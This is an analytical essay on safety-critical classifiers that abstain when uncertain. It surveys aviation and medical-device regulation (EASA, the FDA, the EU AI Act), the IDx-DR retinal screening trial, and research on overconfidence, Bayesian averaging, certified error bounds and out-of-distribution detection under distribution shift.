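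Both methods can show that an image is unfamiliar, but not that it is familiar. An airship on a clear day could pass every check on altitude and brightness even if the training data contained no airships. Correcting an image can also hide a problem, because software can brighten a dark picture until it passes the brightness check, even though it may still contain less detail than one taken in daylight.

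Cima and colleagues therefore ask for an analysis of the chance that an unfamiliar image gets past the check. They are right to ask for this, because the network's performance guarantee does not cover those images. However, the chance is hard to measure. A developer can test the check on snow, smoke and foreign airfields, but the results apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar image that someone thought to collect.

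### Why EASA and Daedalean doubt the safety monitor

Adelard's safety-case template and ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for drones, both rely heavily on a simple safety monitor. When the monitor detects danger, it switches control to a simple recovery function. EASA does not recognise the ASTM standard as an acceptable way of complying with its rules.

Cima and colleagues raise two practical objections. Recovery may be the hardest part of the design, since stopping is not always safe on a runway or a motorway. The monitor may also have to be as complex as the system it checks, because it can detect that a network has missed another aircraft only if it can find that aircraft independently. In that case, they argue, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the network.

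They add that even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that the system detects its failures, however frequent, and not that the network does its job. They propose giving a high assurance level to the network, the tracking software and the check for unfamiliar images together. A monitor around them could not reduce that level.

The objection is convincing for spotting aircraft but weaker for tasks with an independent physical check. Cima and colleagues describe a system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. If the aircraft drifts off the line, GPS and inertial sensors can detect the error without interpreting any image, and the aircraft can brake. The researchers accept that a monitor can be a valid solution in such cases.

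### What EASA asks for in its guidance

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) contains objectives for companies seeking approval for a learned system. EASA describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and meeting them does not guarantee approval. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people and can act under their oversight.

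One objective is that the system be able to indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements such as sensor quality or on an estimate of uncertainty. Another concerns the limits of use. The developer has to define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions the learned component is designed for, with the range and distribution of each. In operation, the system should then monitor:

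- whether its inputs are still within those conditions
- whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits
- whether its confidence is at the specified level

It should also record the results. The developer proposes the confidence level and has to justify it.

A classifier that abstains fits these objectives well, because abstaining is one possible response to low monitored confidence. Confident errors are harder to deal with because they pass the confidence check by definition, and they also pass the other two checks if the input looks ordinary and the output is plausible. Protection against them has to come from the testing and data requirements elsewhere in the paper, and from the safety assessment of the aircraft.

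### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

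In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains what the framework behind the proposal should mean in practice. Developers must show that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", with robustness tests before approval and performance monitoring afterwards. EASA encourages authorities to ask what a system should not be used for and whether its tests cover abnormal conditions and unusual cases. It sets no maximum error rate but says the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

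EASA says a software tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but it does if they rely on an output in safety-related work without that check. Sending only a classifier's uncertain cases to an expert would therefore not be enough to avoid qualification, because nobody would be checking its confident answers.

EASA also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the human role to be realistic in abnormal conditions too. A conflict detector that abstains whenever the radar picture is complicated would give controllers extra work at their busiest moments.

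These rules are not yet law. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and on 10 September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, is to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that lasts until 2027.

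EASA (2026) has opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, which may operate while the responsible person is remote or absent. Such a system cannot rely on handing uncertain cases to someone nearby, so its designers need to give it a safe automatic response.

### How the FDA counts tests with no result

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, had to deal with unclear test results long before it received applications for AI devices. When a laboratory test comes back "equivocal" or "indeterminate", its manufacturer has to decide how to count that result in the accuracy figures. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA advises against discarding equivocal results because doing so is likely to bias the figures.

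Two figures matter here. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Take an invented device and 1,000 patients:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 150 | 40 |
| Negative | 10 | 680 |
| No result | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The accuracy depends on what the manufacturer does with the 120 patients in the third row:

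| Treatment of "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Counted as positive | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Counted as negative | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Counted as a failure | 75.0% | 85.0% |

Excluding people without a result puts both figures near 94%, but no clinic could achieve these figures by acting on the device's results alone. If it refers everyone without a result to a specialist, it sends 120 of the 800 healthy people for an unnecessary examination. If it sends them all home, it misses a quarter of the disease cases.

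The FDA suggests that manufacturers report two sets of figures, one counting equivocal results as positive and one counting them as negative. It also allows other analyses that reflect what doctors do after an equivocal result, such as repeating the test.

The first row of the second table is still useful because, like selective risk, it describes the cases the device answers, but presenting it as the device's accuracy for everyone tested would be a mistake. If coverage is reported beside it (88% overall, 80% for people with the disease and 90% for the others), readers can see how many cases the row leaves out.

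The FDA's guidance is final but not binding. Manufacturers may use another method if it satisfies the law, but those that want a quick review have good reason to follow the guidance.

### IDx-DR, a device that can decline an image

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or result. The FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. IDx-DR was designed for ordinary doctors' surgeries, where staff with little training in eye photography take the pictures.

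If the images are good enough, the device either reports more-than-mild retinopathy and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another test in 12 months. If they are not, it gives no diagnosis, and the operator can try again. In the trial, staff used eye drops to widen the pupils if the first attempts failed.

IDx-DR therefore abstains when image quality is poor, but not when a sharp image shows borderline signs of disease. It classifies a borderline image according to which side of the threshold its score falls on, and the doctor receives the same wording as for an obvious case.

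Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. For comparison, professional photographers took more detailed images, and an independent reading centre graded them without seeing the device's answer. The centre produced a complete diagnosis for 852 people. IDx-DR gave an answer for 819 of them:

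| Device's answer | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The FDA announced a sensitivity of 87.4% (173/198) and a specificity of 89.5% (556/621). Abràmoff and colleagues also give 87.2% and 90.7%, after correcting for their deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients. The targets set before the trial were 85% and 82.5%.

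As defined in the first section, coverage was 819/852 (96.1%) and selective risk was 90/819 (11.0%). The dangerous confident errors are the 25 wrong negatives, which affected one in eight of the people with the disease. Each of them would have gone home with advice to return in a year.

The sensitivity and specificity exclude the 33 people without an answer. The trial counted them in a separate measure, the share of people whose images the device could use (96.1%). This satisfies the main point of the 2007 guidance, since a reader can see how many results are missing, but it does not show how much they could change the sensitivity. If the disease was as common among the 33 as among the others, about eight of them had it. Counting those eight as missed lowers the sensitivity to 84%, just under the target. If all 33 had the disease and were counted as missed, the sensitivity would be 75%.

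Counting the eight as missed is harsh, because a doctor who gets no usable result can send the patient to an eye specialist. If every doctor did this, the eight would count as detected and the sensitivity would be about 88%, but there would be some unnecessary referrals. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on what happens to patients after the device gives no usable result, and the accuracy table doesn't include that information.

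The error rates among the answers also depend on who takes the test. In the trial, about a quarter of the people had more than mild disease, and 4.3% of the negative answers and 27% of the positive ones were wrong. If only 10% had the disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 1.5% of the negatives and 52% of the positives would be wrong. A regulator who limited selective risk would therefore also have to specify the population.

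The FDA accepted these error rates for a screening device, and its reasoning resembles Adelard's benefit claim. Someone who would otherwise have no eye examination is better off with a test that detects seven cases in eight. The argument is weaker for a patient who already sees a specialist every year and might stop going after a negative result.

### What became binding after IDx-DR

IDx-DR was a new kind of device, so the FDA's decision also created a legal category for retinal diagnostic software, with requirements that later devices must meet. Manufacturers must test performance under the expected conditions of use and "across the range of available device outcomes". They must measure how much the output varies with the operator and the camera, and train users to take good images. The label must summarise clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals.

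Unlike the 2007 guidance, these requirements are law. They make it difficult to hide errors in a single accuracy figure, because a wrong negative and a wrong positive count against different outputs. They set no minimum sensitivity or maximum number of unusable images. The FDA judges whether the results are good enough when it reviews each device.

In January 2025 the FDA issued broader draft guidance covering the whole life of a device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and took comments until April. Under the draft, manufacturers should keep test data separate from training data, report performance in relevant groups of patients, and explain how they chose the decision threshold and whether they calibrated the model's output. They should also plan how to detect a decline in performance after release.

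The threshold and calibration items are the most useful part of the FDA's draft guidance for a classifier that abstains, because the reviewer can use them to see which cases the manufacturer chose to leave unanswered. But the draft sets no limit on confident errors. The FDA marks its drafts as not for implementation, and even its final guidance is not binding.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes AI-based safety components of products, such as those used in robot-assisted surgery, among its examples. Diagnostic software also qualifies if EU medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Articles 13 to 15 are the most relevant to uncertain answers.

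Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider, the company that places the system on the market, must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for particular groups of people. If a company knows that its scan classifier works badly for patients with metal implants, it must disclose this even if the classifier's average performance is good.

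Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The requirement on automation bias is the closest the three articles come to addressing the special danger that people will believe a confident error.

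None of the three articles mentions abstention. The recitals, which explain the law without adding obligations, refer to mechanisms that let a system interrupt its operation safely when it detects an anomaly or leaves predetermined limits. A classifier that abstains on unfamiliar inputs fits this description, but the Act does not require classifiers to abstain.

The wording of Article 15 lets a provider declare a classifier's accuracy without its coverage, the share of cases it answers. The FDA's guidance on equivocal results would close this gap. At its high threshold, the classifier in the first section's table answers 70% of cases and gets 0.3% of those wrong. Its provider could satisfy Article 15's wording by declaring 99.7% accuracy among answered cases. A careful assessor should object that users cannot interpret this figure without the coverage, and Article 13's requirement for interpretable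 output supports the objection. It would be simpler if the technical standards required both accuracy and coverage.

Article 9 of the Act requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. A provider could set separate limits for confident errors and abstentions, much as in the level-crossing example. The provider chooses these limits, but they must suit the system's purpose.

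### When the EU rules take effect

Providers do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 to 15. The EU postponed them in 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities that companies depend on were not ready. The European Parliament voted on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), the Council of member states approved the change on 29 June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

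| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect for it comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital that installs a scan classifier in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the declarations required by Article 15. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

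Medical devices may also be exempted from some of the Act's requirements. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where product law has similar AI rules. According to the article, the Commission would use implementing acts, but the published regulation provides for delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can block. An exemption is possible only where the product law gives equivalent protection. Medical-device law already requires sufficient accuracy for the intended purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy, so patients have some protection before 2028.

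The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft systems. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this reason, and aircraft manufacturers will have to look to the final aviation rules for their obligations.

The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency do not qualify. A conflict alert for air traffic controllers should qualify even though it only advises them, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. But the test depends on the purpose the provider declares, which gives companies a reason to describe a borderline product as mere assistance.

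### Whether a confident error counts as worse

These texts mostly call for developers to measure uncertainty and disclose errors. They do not treat a confident error as more serious than an ordinary one, and none sets a general limit on the rate of confident errors.

| Text | Legal force | What it adds on uncertain or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA and Daedalean's research | None | Calibration checks; the chance of missing an unfamiliar input |
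| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | An indication of confidence; monitoring against declared limits |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | General AI assurance and human-factors standards |
| FDA's 2007 statistical guidance | Guidance | Equivocal results stay in the accuracy figures |
| FDA rules for retinal software | Binding | Performance for each output, with confidence intervals |
| FDA's 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | None as a draft | An explanation of thresholds and calibration |
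| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Binding, but high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 | Declared accuracy, human oversight and robustness |

The lack of a common limit on confident errors is reasonable. The same wrong answer may lead to a wasted appointment for a patient or the loss of an aircraft's wing, and a single limit would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. It is harder to defend the lack of a requirement to report confident errors and abstentions together for every safety-critical classifier, since such reporting would not require agreement on how many are acceptable.

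Aviation already has stricter rules of this kind for satellite guidance. For precision approaches, International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards allow at most two chances in ten million per approach that the guidance is dangerously wrong and the crew is not warned within six seconds. They allow up to eight chances in a million that the guidance drops out in any 15 seconds, or about eight in 100,000 over a 150-second approach. The permitted probability of losing guidance is therefore about 400 times that of receiving dangerously wrong guidance without a timely warning. A crew that loses the signal can abandon the approach, but a crew that receives a misleading one may follow it into the ground.

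A regulator could set the same pair of limits for a classifier that checks the runway for obstacles, but proving compliance would be much harder. Engineers understand the physical causes of satellite errors and can calculate many of their effects. A classifier tested only by counting errors would need about 15 million independent test approaches without a confident error to show that it met a limit of two in ten million.

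## Do classifiers stay unsure when conditions change?

Even a large set of test results describes only cases like those tested. The cases change when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a railway runs a module tested in June through a foggy November. Statisticians call it a distribution shift when the cases in use differ from those used for training and testing. A shift would do little harm to a classifier that can abstain if its confidence dropped on the cases it now gets wrong, because it would then abstain on them.

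Supporters of model averaging expect the models to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The statistical bounds assume that conditions do not change, and Adelard advises against relying on the score at all.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from anything it has seen. These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The proof takes four steps:

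1. For any input, some units are active and the rest output zero. While that pattern stays the same, the whole network is a linear formula, so each class's score changes at a constant rate as the input moves.
2. A network has a finite number of units and therefore a finite number of patterns. These divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions.
3. A straight line outwards from the origin crosses only so many borders. After the last one, it stays in the same region forever.
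4. In that region the class scores rise or fall at different constant rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the highest probability approaches 100%.

With two classes, a gap of 3 between the raw scores gives a probability of 95%. If the gap grows in proportion to distance, it is 6 at twice the distance (99.8%) and 12 at four times the distance (99.9994%). Dividing all the scores by a constant, the usual fix for poor calibration, slows this growth but doesn't stop it. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because distant inputs pass it easily.

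The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It is more relevant to a faulty pressure sensor that suddenly reports fifty times the normal value.

Not every classifier has this problem. Hein and colleagues show that a network whose scores depend on closeness to training examples gives the classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from those examples, much like the distance-weighted neighbours in the Exeter trials. They also trained ordinary networks with added noise images, penalising confident answers to them. These networks were less confident on noise and unrelated photographs, and about as accurate on the original task.

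### How a little averaging limits it

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that averaging over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below a fixed limit. They replaced each fixed weight in that layer with a bell-shaped distribution. For two classes, the confidence is then approximately 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), where

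z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Here m is the average score for the input and v is the variance of that score across the possible weights. Far from the data, doubling the distance roughly doubles both m and the spread of the scores, which quadruples v. The numerator and the denominator then grow at the same rate, so z levels off.

The limit can still be high. With a single feature whose weight averages 2 with a variance of 1, confidence never exceeds 96%, so a classifier that answers when its confidence is above 95% could still answer inputs however far away they are. With a variance of 4, the limit falls to 83% and the classifier would abstain. Developers can increase the variance, but this also lowers confidence in ordinary cases.

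Kristiadi and colleagues proved the limit only for two classes, though their experiments with more classes also went well. An ordinary network can get this result without averaging. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability overtakes the others far from the training data.

### When averaging makes things worse

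Most shifts in hospitals and on roads are much milder than an input arbitrarily far from the training data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that Bayesian averaging is less accurate than ordinary training under some of these milder shifts. They used a very thorough form of MCMC that takes hours on eight processors even for a small network. The averaged network beat the ordinary one by more than five percentage points on normal test photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it got 44% right and the ordinary network got 69%.

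Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it has no effect on the training predictions. The data therefore can't narrow down that weight, and each sampled model has a random value for it from the prior. If a later image has a bright corner, each model multiplies the brightness by its own random weight and passes the result on. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes this unused weight to zero, so a bright corner doesn't affect the ordinary network's prediction.

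The same thing can happen with any combination of inputs that never varies in training. For example, a hospital's scanner might always leave a black border, and its replacement might print the patient's number there. The ordinary network would almost ignore the number, while the networks that make up the averaged one would each respond to it at random.

Random predictions could in principle be useful, since the Exeter group's uncertainty envelope relies on disagreement. But if a classifier abstains on every scan with a number in the border, even though the scans are readable, it has stopped working. Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem with a prior that keeps such weights close to zero. In their tests, deep ensembles mostly avoided the problem because each member goes through ordinary training.

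### Newer tests on natural shifts

Much of this older evidence comes from artificial distortions of small images. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) used naturally occurring shifts. Its networks classified four-second stretches of recordings as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They were trained on 169 day-long recordings from mice, then tested on similar mice and on five other groups, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats.

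The table shows three of the methods they compared on two network designs. F1 is a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed and false detections. The last column gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Network | Method | F1, similar mice | F1, shifted groups | Average selective risk, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 5.4% |
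| | Last-layer averaging | 89.7 | 76.0 | 5.4% |
| | Ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 | 2.7% |
| CNN-GRU | Single network | 90.5 | 77.1 | 5.5% |
| | Last-layer averaging | 90.5 | 77.1 | 5.5% |
| | Ensemble of ten | 91.3 | 79.7 | 3.6% |

The ensembles cut the average selective risk by a third to a half, so they are clearly worth using in a classifier that abstains. But the first ensemble recovered less than half of the accuracy its single network had lost under the shift, and the second recovered about a fifth. The shifted groups were small, with four to 28 recordings each.

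Last-layer averaging, the method with the proven limit on confidence, made no visible difference, probably because the training recordings contain more than 3.6 million labelled stretches. That much data leaves little doubt about the last layer's weights, so v is tiny. In the one-feature example above, a variance of 0.01 would put the limit so close to 100% that no realistic threshold could use it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed that a last-layer Bayesian classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they gave it more training data, until it was hardly better than an ordinary network.

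Sørensen and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty could identify stretches spoiled by artefacts, meaning signals that don't come from the animal's sleep. On their scale, a perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The single U-Sleep network scored 0.44, so its uncertainty tended to be lower on the spoiled stretches. The ensemble of ten scored only 0.51.

Results for images are similar. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble was the best calibrated of four methods on severely corrupted photographs, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. It classified 57.5% of the photographs correctly.

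A shift that made a classifier less accurate would be tolerable if abstention still removed the errors. A classifier that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without a mistake if it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal. They tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital. On the photographs, the shortfall grew with the distortion. The classifiers made more errors and also got worse at ranking them below the correct answers, and the paper describes them as "over-confidently wrong".

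### The assumption that fails

Statistical bounds do not require good confidence scores, but they do require the labelled cases to be a fair sample of future cases. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order in which the labelled and future cases could arrive is equally likely. If this holds, a threshold that works for the labelled cases will probably work for future ones.

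Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes what is left. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives a method that limits the expected harm from any model's answers, assuming only exchangeability. The exact binomial limit requires independence.

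Data from a new scanner or a new type of machine comes from a different distribution than the labelled sample. The labelled sample cannot show this difference, because it contains only data from the old distribution.

### The 2026 audit of error guarantees

Zhou and Wang measured how much this matters for classifiers that abstain. They compared four rules for setting the threshold. One is uncertified and uses only the observed error rate. The other three are certified and are based on Hoeffding's inequality, the exact binomial limit and a newer "betting" limit. The betting method places an imaginary bet on each labelled case against the claim that the true error rate is above some value, and rejects the claim if the winnings grow large enough. Its limit is slightly looser than the binomial one for right-or-wrong answers, but it also handles graded losses.

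Zhou and Wang allowed the certified rules a 10% chance of exceeding their target. In the simulations mentioned earlier, which had no shift and a target of 5%, the uncertified rule exceeded the target in 49% of trials when a tenth of all cases were potential errors, and in 73% when three tenths were. The certified rules never exceeded it, but at this target they abstained on almost every case.

They then turned to two sets of real data:

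- The sound data had 200 clips from each of seven types of machine, such as fans, gearboxes and valves, and half the clips were abnormal. Zhou and Wang tried four ways of scoring the clips, all of them weak.
- The image data had 800 genuine pictures and 100 fakes from each of seven AI image generators. The detector here was considerably better.

In both tasks, the detector can pass an item as normal or genuine, or it can abstain, so its errors are the faults and fakes it passes. When the cases were split at random into labelled and test sets, the uncertified rule exceeded the error limit in 20% to 68% of splits for the sounds and 34% to 52% for the images. The certified rules exceeded it in at most 2% of splits.

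To study shift, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. They set thresholds on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives the share of trials in which the error rate exceeded the target.

| Rule | Target | Random split | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
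| Exact binomial | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Exact binomial | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Uncertified | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all three targets, the binomial and betting rules exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials on unseen groups. Zhou and Wang describe this range as far above the 10% tolerance, which is true of the upper end but not of the results at the 5% target. The same rules worked well on the same data when it was split randomly, so the unseen groups must have caused the problem, not the formulas.

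The real data give more mixed support. With fakes from unseen generators, the binomial rule exceeded the target in 2% of trials when the target was 10% and in 6% when it was 20%, both within tolerance. With unseen machine types, it exceeded the target in 18% to 26% of trials for three of the four scoring methods. But the scores were too weak to certify much at stricter targets, so those trials used a target of 40%, which is too high for a safety-critical system.

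### One hard group

The overruns came from a few groups that were harder than the rest. For one of the scoring methods, valves caused essentially all of them. The binomial rule overran in 63% of trials when the test set included valves and in none when it didn't. The detector could barely tell a faulty valve from a working one.

At the 20% target, the rule never overran when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest image generators. It overran in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. The average overrun rate looks harmless because only one of the 35 ways to choose three generators from seven picks those three. But a system in use encounters a particular combination, not the average, and it fails if that combination is the three hardest generators.

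A pooled guarantee applies only to the mix of cases in the labelled sample, so one group can have a high error rate while the guarantee still holds, as with the implant patients. If next year's cases all come from that group, the error rate can far exceed the target even though the original calculation was correct.

Zhou and Wang's remedy, shown in the last column of the table, sets a separate threshold for each labelled group and applies the strictest one to everyone. With the binomial rule and a 10% target, this reduced overruns from 27% to 1% of trials, but it also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%. Coverage fell so far because each group has only about 200 labelled cases, and the 10% chance of failure has to be divided among the groups as well as the candidate thresholds. By the formula for error-free answers given earlier, every group then needs at least 83 correct answers in a row, starting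 from its most confident case. The hardest group rarely achieves this, and because its threshold is the strictest, it applies to everyone.

Even this does not guarantee anything for a new group, which may be harder than all the labelled ones.

### Reweighting the labelled cases

If developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can weight the labelled cases to match, as in the level-crossing calculation. If fog will be twice as common as in the sample, each foggy case counts twice and the others slightly less than once. Weighting works only for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input does not. It also can't replace missing evidence, such as when the sample has no labelled closures in fog.

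Large weights make an estimate less steady. If 60% of closures will be foggy, each of the 30 foggy cases in a sample of 1,000 counts 20 times. By a common rule of thumb, the whole sample is then only about as informative as 82 unweighted cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows the same effect in its guarantee, where the allowance for random variation grows in proportion to the bound on the weights. Developers can shrink the weights to make the estimate steadier, but this corrects for only part of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best compromise depends on things developers don't know, such as how severe the shift is.

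The weights usually have to be estimated too. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a classifier that must meet both a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage. Their method certified a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the true weights, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. It made no false certifications in either case, so the loss was almost entirely in usefulness.

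The eight successes also relied on the assumption that the shift followed a fixed list of groups. Liu and colleagues proved that without some such structure, no procedure can give this guarantee for every possible shift, however much data it has. When they tried to certify a question-answering system under a shift from one collection of texts to a collection of news articles, their method did not certify any threshold.

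### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also leave the bound unchanged and try to screen out unfamiliar cases with a detector. Most of these detectors reuse the classifier itself. Some measure how uncertain its output is, and others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal features, the quantities it calculates just before assigning a class.

Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement shows whether an input is unlike the training data. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns only the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane may happen to have the features of a dog. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, because the network had not been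 trained to tell dogs from cats.

They also tested 14 large image classifiers with detectors based on output confidence, set to pass 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. Detection improved slowly as models got bigger.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps mainly with inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last class. It put bottles and cans in that class but did poorly on hamsters and mice. This adds to the doubt about the input checkers in the fail-controlled designs, which may have been trained on cases like those used to test them. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to be unsure about a broad collection of outside images lowered its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images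 by more than ten percentage points.

Their criticism is a little too broad for safety work, where detecting novelty matters only if it helps avoid errors. Accepting a scan from a new machine does no harm if the classifier reads it correctly. The criticism applies in full when the input belongs to a class the network has never learned, such as a new kind of tumour, because every answer the network can give is wrong.

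A shift is easier to recognise from many cases than from one. Sørensen and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over a whole day's recording and could separate shifted recordings from ordinary ones fairly well. Both ensembles scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A hospital could likewise notice within a week that its new scanner's images look different, but the classifier would already have given answers for that week's scans.

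*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift must either assume some structure or let the system abstain on some inputs. A classifier that can abstain can therefore have guarantees that are impossible for one forced to answer, but it may abstain on most inputs after a large shift.

### Limiting where the system may operate

Car makers and aviation regulators often prefer to define the conditions in which a classifier may operate and switch it off outside them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They started from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind something, and traced it back to conditions that sensors can measure. They then set numerical ranges for rain, fog, snow, lighting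 and speed. While the car drives, a program combines the current readings with evidence about the model and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly.

Choosing the limits is the weak point. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs with a decision tree trained on simulated drives. One resulting rule permits driving at over 57 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is 2.6 km or less, but forbids it when visibility is better. Poorer visibility should not make driving more acceptable, so the rule presumably reflects a quirk of the simulated data. Someone therefore needs to review learned limits before a safety case relies on them.

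Operating limits reduce availability, since the car can't park itself in thick fog. They also cover only conditions that someone listed and a sensor can measure. A weather limit, for example, would not have caught the problem with valves in Zhou and Wang's detectors.

### What each approach has to concede

In Bayesian averaging, a closer approximation to the posterior is not necessarily safer. The ensembles that perform best under shift are only loosely Bayesian, and the method that needs little compute and has a theorem behind it can have no effect. The Exeter trials don't settle the question, because their training and test cases came from the same sources. Disagreement between models is still useful evidence, but developers have to show on shifted data that the models disagree on the cases the classifier gets wrong.

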